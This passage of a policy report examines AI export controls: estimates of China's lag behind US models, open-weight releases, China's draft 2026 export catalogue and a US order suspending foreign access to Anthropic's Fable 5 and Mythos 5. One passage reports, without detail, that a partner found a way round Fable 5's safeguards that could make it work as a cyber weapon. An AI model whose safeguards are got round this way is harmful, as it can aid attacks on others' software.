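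DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 97 per cent in one mathematics contest, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a private software test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 per cent against 78, and on a private set of abstract puzzles, 46 against 79. A developer can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones deserve more weight. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

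Other estimates compare different things. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
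|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Best Chinese models with best American models, in five subject areas | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026, in NDTV | Two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, with closed models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months, against 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models with the frontier | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | One Chinese model, GLM-5.3, with one American model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

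The AISI and Mozilla figures are open-to-closed lags, which measure how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as one a company keeps on its own servers. This lag would shrink without any progress in China if an American company released the best open-weight model tomorrow. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, China's open models would make it look further behind the frontier than it is. The open-to-closed lag looks similar to the China-to-US lag in 2026 because the leading open-weight models happen to be Chinese. Only the China-to-US lag bears directly on a control aimed at China, and even that lag does not measure the delay the control caused.

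Rankings on the day of a release can mislead even more. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in a test of web-page programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with earlier estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on a widely used index from the company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

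When CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 together, it did much worse than the American models at breaking into software, though better than the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI called the comparison preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rests on a single set of 41 tasks. In earlier evaluations, CAISI also found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in September 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking behind them two months later, although it was the best Chinese model yet. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but still behind American models.

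Chinese models have therefore stayed some months behind for more than a year, neither catching up nor clearly falling further back. Tom's Hardware suggested in November 2026 that the gap could grow to nine months, but that is a forecast based on tighter access to chips and to American models' outputs. The AI Frontiers commentary *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded from similar test scores that chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, but test scores alone can't settle that.

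### What the leading laboratories still publish

The lag has held steady while American laboratories have published less about their best models. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. An annual transparency index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities gave the major developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although part of the drop may reflect a change in the criteria. Large American developers still issue long documents with each new model in 2026, but these mostly cover test results and safety measures and don't include enough detail for a competitor to repeat the training.

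The unpublished part of the work has probably grown as well. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024, with a projected rise to 55 per cent by late 2026. This stage includes reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1. General text comes largely from the public web, but post-training depends on well-chosen questions and reliable ways of checking the answers, which companies build or buy and have little reason to share. Qian adds that China's industry for such data is still at a very early stage.

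Some Chinese developers remain more open. Guo and colleagues give the learning rate, the number of attempts per question and the length of each training stage for R1, and DeepSeek also published a technical report with V4. American engineers can therefore study how DeepSeek trained R1, but OpenAI has not published a similar account of o1 for Chinese engineers to study. If American developers lost access to Chinese papers, their position would be somewhat like that of the biochemists after 1914, except that their own country leads the field.

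Companies also keep secrets from domestic competitors, and OpenAI withheld o1's method from Google as well as from DeepSeek. But engineers often move between American laboratories, many of which are in the same few cities, and take their tacit knowledge with them. Few of the researchers in Qian's figures took theirs to China. A secret method may therefore reach an American competitor sooner than a Chinese one, even if no export control covers it.

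## Open model weights under US and Chinese export rules

DeepSeek released R1's weights along with its paper, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. A paper describes what a developer did, as far as the developer can put it into words, while the weights also reflect data that the developer never released and judgement that nobody wrote down. Someone who downloads the weights gets a working model but does not learn how to make its successor.

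An open-weight model closely resembles the finished programs that earlier controls withheld, except that its owner gives it away. US export law does not control such models because they are published. In October 2026, China, which produces the leading open-weight models, proposed bringing the release of its largest ones under its export-licensing system.

### What a downloaded model still needs

A common rule of thumb for the work of training a language model is

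operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The American company Meta trained the version of its first Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that the model reads). Anyone who downloads the model can skip this training, which took about 7.8 × 10²² operations and would take a chip doing 100 trillion useful operations a second about 25 years.

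The recipient may still want to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples relevant to a particular job. With 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, the formula gives 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 11 hours on the same chip, which a university department can afford. Finding good examples and testing whether the model has improved usually take longer than the training, and having the weights doesn't help with either.

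Running the model also takes hardware, and larger models need much more of it. At two bytes per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter Llama needs 26 gigabytes of memory and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. A model with two trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips, to hold its weights. Processing text takes additional memory, and serving many users at once takes far more. Chip controls can therefore still limit use of the largest open models after controls on their weights have become pointless.

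### ChatBIT and the Chinese army's choice of models

The best-known military example is ChatBIT. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had built the model on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could gather and process intelligence and answer questions. They hoped to use later versions for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

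The June 2024 paper on ChatBIT claimed that the model beat some others that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone in the army was using the model. A fine-tuned model will often beat a more general one on questions resembling its training examples, so such a claim is easy to make. ChatBIT is good evidence that army-linked researchers experimented with an American model, but very weak evidence that the army put it into service.

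Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. That policy is a licence condition, not an export control, and Meta has few ways to enforce it against someone who already has the model file. The company also called a single, outdated version of Llama irrelevant to the competition with China. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president for AI research at Meta, said that 100,000 records were very little compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already trained Llama on trillions of tokens. The small dataset raises doubts about how much military knowledge the researchers added, but it also shows how little a group needs to contribute once someone else has paid for the training.

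Denying Llama to these researchers would probably have made little difference by the time they published. The Chinese company Baichuan released a 13-billion-parameter model in July 2023, and Alibaba released a 14-billion-parameter model that September. If the project began in the spring of 2023, Llama may have let it start some months earlier. By June 2024 the researchers could have switched to a Chinese model and repeated the fine-tuning in days, though they might have had to redo some of their testing.

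Procurement records suggest that the army has since moved to domestic models. In June 2025 Recorded Future, an American company that analyses security threats, concluded from such records that the army and China's defence industry had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly early that year. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a larger set of papers, patents and procurement notices. About a dozen army tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what an office wants to buy but doesn't show whether the product arrived or worked, and the army does not publish all its purchases. Even so, a buyer who requests a Chinese model has little need of an American one, so withholding American open models will deny China less as Chinese ones become more capable.

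### The American control that nobody enforced

In July 2024, before the US government tried to control any model weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency like BIS, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. It recommended that the government not restrict them for the time being, but collect evidence so that it could act later if the risks grew. The agency wanted officials to judge an open model's *marginal* risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other existing technology. For ChatBIT, that would be the difference between Llama and the next-best model its makers could have downloaded.

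BIS followed the same reasoning in January 2025, when it created classification 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them anywhere would have required a licence, with exceptions for some trusted companies and countries. According to Mondaq, BIS also extended its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, so that American rules would apply to the new category worldwide. Training the 13-billion-parameter Llama took roughly a thousandth of the threshold number of operations, so the control would not have affected ChatBIT even if it had covered open models.

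The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not cover open model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time, and that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. BIS also planned to exclude closed models that were weaker than the strongest open model, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. This exclusion built a foreign-availability test into the control, so a strong open release by a Chinese company could have freed a closed American model from the licence requirement.

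Just Security also cites a political reason for the exemption, the backlash against California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal to impose safety duties on developers of large models. Many supporters of open models had opposed the bill because they feared liability for what other people did with published weights.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS told his officials not to enforce the rule and announced that the agency would rescind it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the formal repeal came in a rule effective on 19 November 2026, which mainly concerns chips and remote access to them and removed 4E091 along with most of the 2025 framework. BIS stated in that rule that the earlier one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's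 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

There is therefore no delay to measure. Even if 4E091 had been enforced, it would have applied mostly to weights that companies were already guarding. In practice it would have affected deliberate transfers, such as an American developer placing a copy of its model in a foreign data centre or selling one to a foreign government. Closed weights are presumably now EAR99 again, so giving them to a company on the Entity List should still need a licence.

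### Before and after the file goes public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the weights are a possible chokepoint because they are scarce and a government can forbid their transfer. Afterwards, anyone can copy them, but the hardware to run them, the services that rent it out, and the engineers who can adapt a large model remain scarce. Controls on these resources cannot target one model, since the same chips can run any of them.

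A Just Security article predicts that attempts to keep open models from particular foreign users will be porous and will disrupt American innovation and influence. The first prediction is hard to dispute, because a blocked user needs only one unblocked person to pass on a copy, and the copy is as good as the original. A separate Just Security article considers controls more effective on physical items, such as chip-making equipment, and accepts that controls may delay a rival. But it doubts that they can decide who leads in AI when developers on every continent are building on released weights.

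A government could therefore reliably withhold open weights only before they are published. This creates a constitutional difficulty for the United States. A file on a public website is available in the US and China at the same time, so requiring a licence to export open weights would in practice mean requiring one to publish them at home. The courts in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case objected to a similar requirement, though the appeal ruling never became binding.

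Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. Nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading a trillion numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code, but researchers do publish weights to communicate with one another and study them to find out how a model works. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed. Under that approach, the government has to show a substantial interest and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A narrow rule for a model with demonstrated military uses might pass that test, but a rule for every model above a certain size would be harder to defend.

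Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also regards the question as open, and concludes that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way. Judge Fletcher's objections to the encryption rules suggest that these protections might be firm deadlines, limits on official discretion, and a right to challenge a refusal in court. Each would make the control slower or easier to contest, which is a drawback if the government believes a particular release is dangerous.

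### China's draft of October 2026

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open weights, while Washington prepared to put some Chinese developers on the Entity List. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, in Announcement 48. Of these additions, 23 concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power.

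Restricted technologies need an export licence, and prohibited ones may not leave at all. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions in the AI part. The prohibitions include certain programs that generate malicious code, AI agents for highly sensitive uses such as defence systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", its most sensitive category. Most of the large-model provisions are restrictions, and the main one covers the "core technology" of a model that meets any of these conditions:

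- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

A model needs a licence if it meets any one of the three capability conditions, though press reports left some doubt about this. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a category of sensitive information one step below core data. That seems to merge two separate entries. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate test with its own exceptions, and call the three capability conditions alternatives. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also joins the three with "or". A two-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages would therefore need a licence.

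The important-data entry has no size threshold, so it could cover much smaller models. A developer is exempt if the data were lawfully available to the public. A developer is also exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material and it meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data in its answers. The control can apply even if the raw data stay in China, so a company that trained a model on restricted material there might need permission to send the weights alone abroad.

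The three capability tests cover very different models. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates from Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ training operations by 20 October. The highest estimates were about a fifth of that. But four models had more than two trillion parameters, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. These models can have so many parameters and still fall below the operations threshold because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. By the usual naming convention, the Alibaba model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion for each token, and only those 95 billion count in the formula for training operations. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, many times what developers have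 usually reported. China chose the same operations threshold as the abandoned American control, but the parameter threshold is the one that currently has an effect.

More models may soon cross the line of two trillion parameters. According to The Straits Times, Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek and several other developers to pass two trillion, but notes that a developer could design a model to stay just below the line.

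The ranking test is the vaguest of the three. The draft does not name a body to do the ranking, and the categories include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. A model could come under control because it was efficient to train and widely used. Akin adds that the ranking at the time of export is the one that applies, so the same weights might need a licence in March but not in June.

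### How a foreign user gets the model

A developer's obligations depend heavily on how the model reaches people abroad. A ministry spokesman explained this in answers reprinted by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The table combines those answers with the text of the announcement.

| Route | Treatment of a restricted model under the draft |
|---|---|
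| Weights or papers already public | Outside the control |
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the control |
| A light version running on the user's own device | Outside the control |
| New weights that the developer releases openly | Licence needed, expected to be automatic |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, may be automatic |
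| Installation on other servers abroad | Licence needed |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who sends questions to a server in China gets answers, but the weights stay in China. The draft separates underlying capabilities such as weights from the products and services built on them, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

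The Chinese draft differs most from American law in how it treats new releases. In the United States, the developer alone decides whether to publish. Under the draft, a developer would apparently have to apply for a licence before opening the weights of a restricted model. The ministry says it will grant licences for open-sourcing almost immediately, with clearance on filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The licence might be a formality, but officials could still delay an application.

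The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. This covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take ownership or control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence to use model weights as an example. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, intended use and approximate price.

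It is unclear whether posting weights for anyone to download counts as well. ChinaTalk found that the registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk connects the clause on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Chinese authorities used a security review to have that deal reversed, and in future they could use export licensing to stop a similar one.

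The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue in the following weeks. On 20 November, Akin described the scope of both the control and the registration duty as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as proposals, though the firm may have written it earlier. So registration is the only new duty known to bind Chinese developers so far.

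### What Beijing may want

The ministry describes the revision as routine maintenance of a catalogue it has updated since 2001, and says it is aimed at no particular country. It also says that the AI entries should keep dangerous technology away from hostile users and under human control. That rationale fits the ban on malicious-code tools well enough, but it fits the large-model entry poorly, because a hostile user could still query the model over the internet, or download the weights once the developer had its automatic licence.

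Others see the draft as a way to protect Chinese industry. Chinese analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, say that China used to import most of its technology but now exports it too, so it has to prevent the outflow of core technologies. This explains why the draft exempts hosted access, which brings in foreign customers while keeping the weights in China, but not why the ministry would promise near-instant permission to give the weights away.

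A third reading is that the draft is a way to bargain with the United States. In Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* presents it as a counter to American chip restrictions. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, argues that Beijing now has leverage in fields where it leads. There is a precedent from 2020, when, as The Straits Times recalls, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless it sold its American business. This gave the Chinese government a say in any sale. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly argues that Beijing is using the new draft to show that it could close the outflow, without actually doing so.

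This last account fits the text best. The draft would leave nearly every current route open but give officials oversight of most routes that carry the weights themselves. The account also fits the interim registration, which ChinaTalk thinks will give the ministry better data for its final decision. Officials can want this power without agreeing on when to use it. Beijing may not have settled on one purpose yet, and several agencies with different aims may have contributed entries to the same list.

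Restricting the release of open weights abroad would also hurt China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares open weights to the telecoms equipment Huawei sold around the world, arguing that Chinese companies give the models away, sell products around them, and gain from the resulting dependence. A foreign company has less reason to build on Chinese models if it thinks the next version may never be released.

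### What the draft could deny

The draft would not recall weights that are already public. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, almost three months before the announcement. Americans can keep running and fine-tuning them whatever Beijing decides, and an American cloud company can install them without Moonshot's help. A future restriction would cut off access to later versions.

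How much that matters depends on the user. The leading American laboratories have stronger models of their own and would lose little capability. They might miss the technical papers more. The restricted "core technology" includes architecture, methods for improving training and ways to make a model run faster, all of which DeepSeek has described in print. Papers already published are exempt, but the ministry's list of cases for automatic licensing includes open-sourcing but not the first publication of a paper. The list is open-ended, so new papers may well get the same treatment. If they did not, American engineers would lose access to research of a kind they now read for free.

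Start-ups, universities and companies that run models on their own machines have more to lose, in the United States and in countries such as India. They chose open weights to keep their data in-house or because they could not afford to pay for every query. If the supply of Chinese models stopped, they could keep using the last Chinese release, pay for a hosted model, or switch to an open model from elsewhere. Shivam describes one effort to provide such open models, the Nemotron Coalition, which the chip company Nvidia set up in March 2026 with developers including the French company Mistral AI. Because the strongest open models come from China, switching to one from elsewhere would probably mean accepting a weaker model for a while.

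The old weights would lose value faster for some firms than for others. A firm that uses a model to summarise contracts may be content with it for years, but one that sells a programming assistant competes with products built on the newest models and would be at a disadvantage within months.

The draft rule may speed up the releases it would later control. It does not cover published weights, so according to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to release their largest models before the rule is final. A developer that does so never needs a licence for that model, and foreign users keep the copies they have downloaded.

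## Cutting off foreign access to hosted models

China's draft barely affects hosted models, which people use over the internet. Nearly all users of the most capable American models use them this way. Because users have no copy of a hosted model, the provider can cut off a person, a country or everyone within hours, which is impossible once people have downloaded a program. American companies have shut out Chinese customers for years under their own rules. In June 2026 the US government used an export control to shut out foreigners for the first time.

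### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic made themselves

OpenAI never opened its services to mainland China, but many Chinese developers used them anyway. In June 2024 it warned customers that from 9 July it would do more to block requests from unsupported countries to its API, which lets other software use its models.

Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, responded within about a day by offering OpenAI's Chinese users free tokens and help switching to their own models. Some Chinese companies had copied the format of OpenAI's interface, so to switch, a programmer only had to change an address and a model name, then test whether the product still worked. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said eligible business customers in China could keep using them. The block probably affected small developers without an Azure contract the most.

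In September 2025 Anthropic went further by barring any company more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, even if the company itself operated elsewhere. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that Chinese-owned firms had been substantial customers. Zhipu again offered free tokens, and a programming subscription far cheaper than Anthropic's.

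Both companies chose these rules themselves, and either could have reversed its own without anyone's permission. The Chinese offers show that substitutes were already on sale when the rules were introduced, so customers who found a Chinese model good enough lost little more than the time it took to switch. But the firms paying for Claude, Anthropic's model, presumably thought it was better than the cheaper Chinese ones, and they may have had to accept worse results for longer. The free tokens show that the sellers were eager to win these customers, but we can't infer from them how many switched.

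### ChatGPT in scientific papers from countries without it

A block can serve as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes a tool away from some people but not others. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) asked in *Where there's a will there's a way* whether scientists used ChatGPT less in countries where OpenAI did not allow it, such as China, Russia and Iran.

The researchers could not see who had an account, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, papers posted before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". They collected thousands of abstracts, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The classifier averages the probabilities from four standard statistical methods and flags an abstract if the average is above one half. In tests on scientific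 abstracts, it did better than two widely used commercial detectors.

By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 22 per cent of abstracts from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with access. The table compares the two groups of countries over two periods, after adjusting for subject and month. In the first ten weeks ChatGPT had no major competitor, so hardly anyone could have been using another chatbot.

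| Preprints | First ten weeks of ChatGPT | Whole period to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | 7.9 points higher without access |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | 2.1 points lower without access (could be chance) | 2.2 points higher without access |

The ten-week figures are the cleanest, but they contain little information. The biomedical regression implies that the classifier flagged about 3 per cent of abstracts in those weeks, hardly more than the 2 per cent it flagged before ChatGPT existed. So few biomedical scientists in any country had started using ChatGPT that a block could have halved their number without noticeably changing the figures.

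Many more scientists used ChatGPT over the whole period, but differences in demand make countries harder to compare. A scientist in Shanghai has more reason than one in Boston to want help with English, so Chinese use could exceed American use even if the block had deterred many people. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in those without access. This reduces the language problem, but China supplied more than 80 per cent of the preprints from countries without access, so the test largely compares China with neighbours such as South Korea, whose scientists may differ from Chinese ones in other ways.

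The study has other weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. Researchers in countries with access might use ChatGPT for programming but not for their abstracts, and the classifier would miss them. The prompts used to make the training examples may not match what scientists typed. The data end before July 2024, so they cover OpenAI's earlier restrictions but not the tighter block.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. There is good evidence that the restrictions did not stop Chinese scientists from using ChatGPT for help with their English, but weaker evidence on whether use would have been higher without them. The finding may not extend to companies, because polishing an abstract takes only a few requests, while a commercial product may send millions and needs a reliable supplier. A block could reduce commercial use considerably while barely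 affecting individual scientists.

Italians could not use ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe before and after the block. In their first paper, on more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, they found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later paper, on more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Losing one chatbot for a month evidently did no large, lasting damage, though chatbots were much less useful to programmers in early 2023 than they are now.

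### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against that use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). BIS had used the same kind of letter against the chip-design companies in 2025. Such a letter binds one company, takes effect at once, and requires no published rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the letter to Anthropic the first enforced export control on access to an AI model.

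Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave only a general reason. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said publicly that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

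Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. The company had seen the technique expose a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. Neither side was neutral, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the administration had been feuding with it over military use of its models. The public evidence does not settle how serious the bypass was.

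The order also shut out Anthropic's own employees if they were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein thought these might include some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claim that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them.

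Lutnick loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

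Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. Mayer Brown describes a release in which the developer limited access at the government's request and called this a short-term step. Such an arrangement is still a company rule, but a company that has just seen a competitor receive an export order may not feel free to refuse.

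### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program for errors. The model runs on a server, and she sees only the text it returns, not the weights, source code or design. The order treated this exchange as an export of the model, but it is doubtful that the law supports that treatment.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out most of the case against the government. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough. Running a compiled program does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code, so it is hard to see why querying a model should. Mayer Brown adds that when BIS acted, its website still carried the three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which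 it had taken its earlier view of remote use.

The government's best argument may be that some of the models' replies might themselves be controlled exports. Equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks can be controlled, so, as Rozenshtein explains, a reply with the information needed to build them might be controlled too. But most replies contain no such information, and the letter named the models, not their replies. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous replies, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

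Commerce could also argue that a rival with enough of a hosted model's answers can train its own model on them, so access gradually lets the rival copy the model. This would explain why ordinary replies matter, but it would apply equally to every hosted model, including those the order did not restrict.

The Harvard Law Review post suggests that the publication exemption might have protected Anthropic, because Fable 5 was already in wide use. This defence seems weak for the model itself, because Anthropic had let the public use it but had never released the weights.

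The letter relied on two powers. The first, in section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order also covered users in Canada and Britain. The second comes from section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which contains the three statutory factors and also allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required. Officials may therefore have given little thought to whether foreigners could get an equivalent elsewhere, which was central to Anthropic's objection.

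Congress had meanwhile been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law as of mid-November, according to WilmerHale. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. According to BIS (2026), its November rule on remote access deals with chips and servers. Chips physically leave the country, so the rule doesn't resolve the question for hosted models.

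A court may not soon resolve whether a hosted model's reply counts as an export. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could do better next time by publishing technical criteria in the temporary series it once used for satellite-image software. Developers would then know which models the government was worried about, but the criteria would not make a model's reply an export.

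### A Chinese release the next morning

Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to Washington. They also cite a model based on Alibaba's Qwen that the city of Rio de Janeiro published a day later, and one that the Japanese company Sakana advertised as free of export-control risk. They argue that denying access drives foreign customers to Chinese open models, which nobody can switch off, and may speed up the competitors it is meant to hold back.

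The release dates cannot support the second claim. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*), and Z.ai could not have trained a model that large overnight. It had finished or nearly finished training before Lutnick wrote his letter, so at most the order affected when Z.ai announced the model and how it advertised it. The open release may have come later, since Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that paying subscribers got GLM-5.2 on 13 June and that the company promised the weights for the following week.

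There is better evidence that people expected more demand for such models. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order, according to Fortune (2026), although investors were also reacting to the new model. A company deciding which model to build on now had a concrete reason to worry about American ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* also argues that the shutdown helped Chinese open-weight developers and showed that American AI could be shut off.

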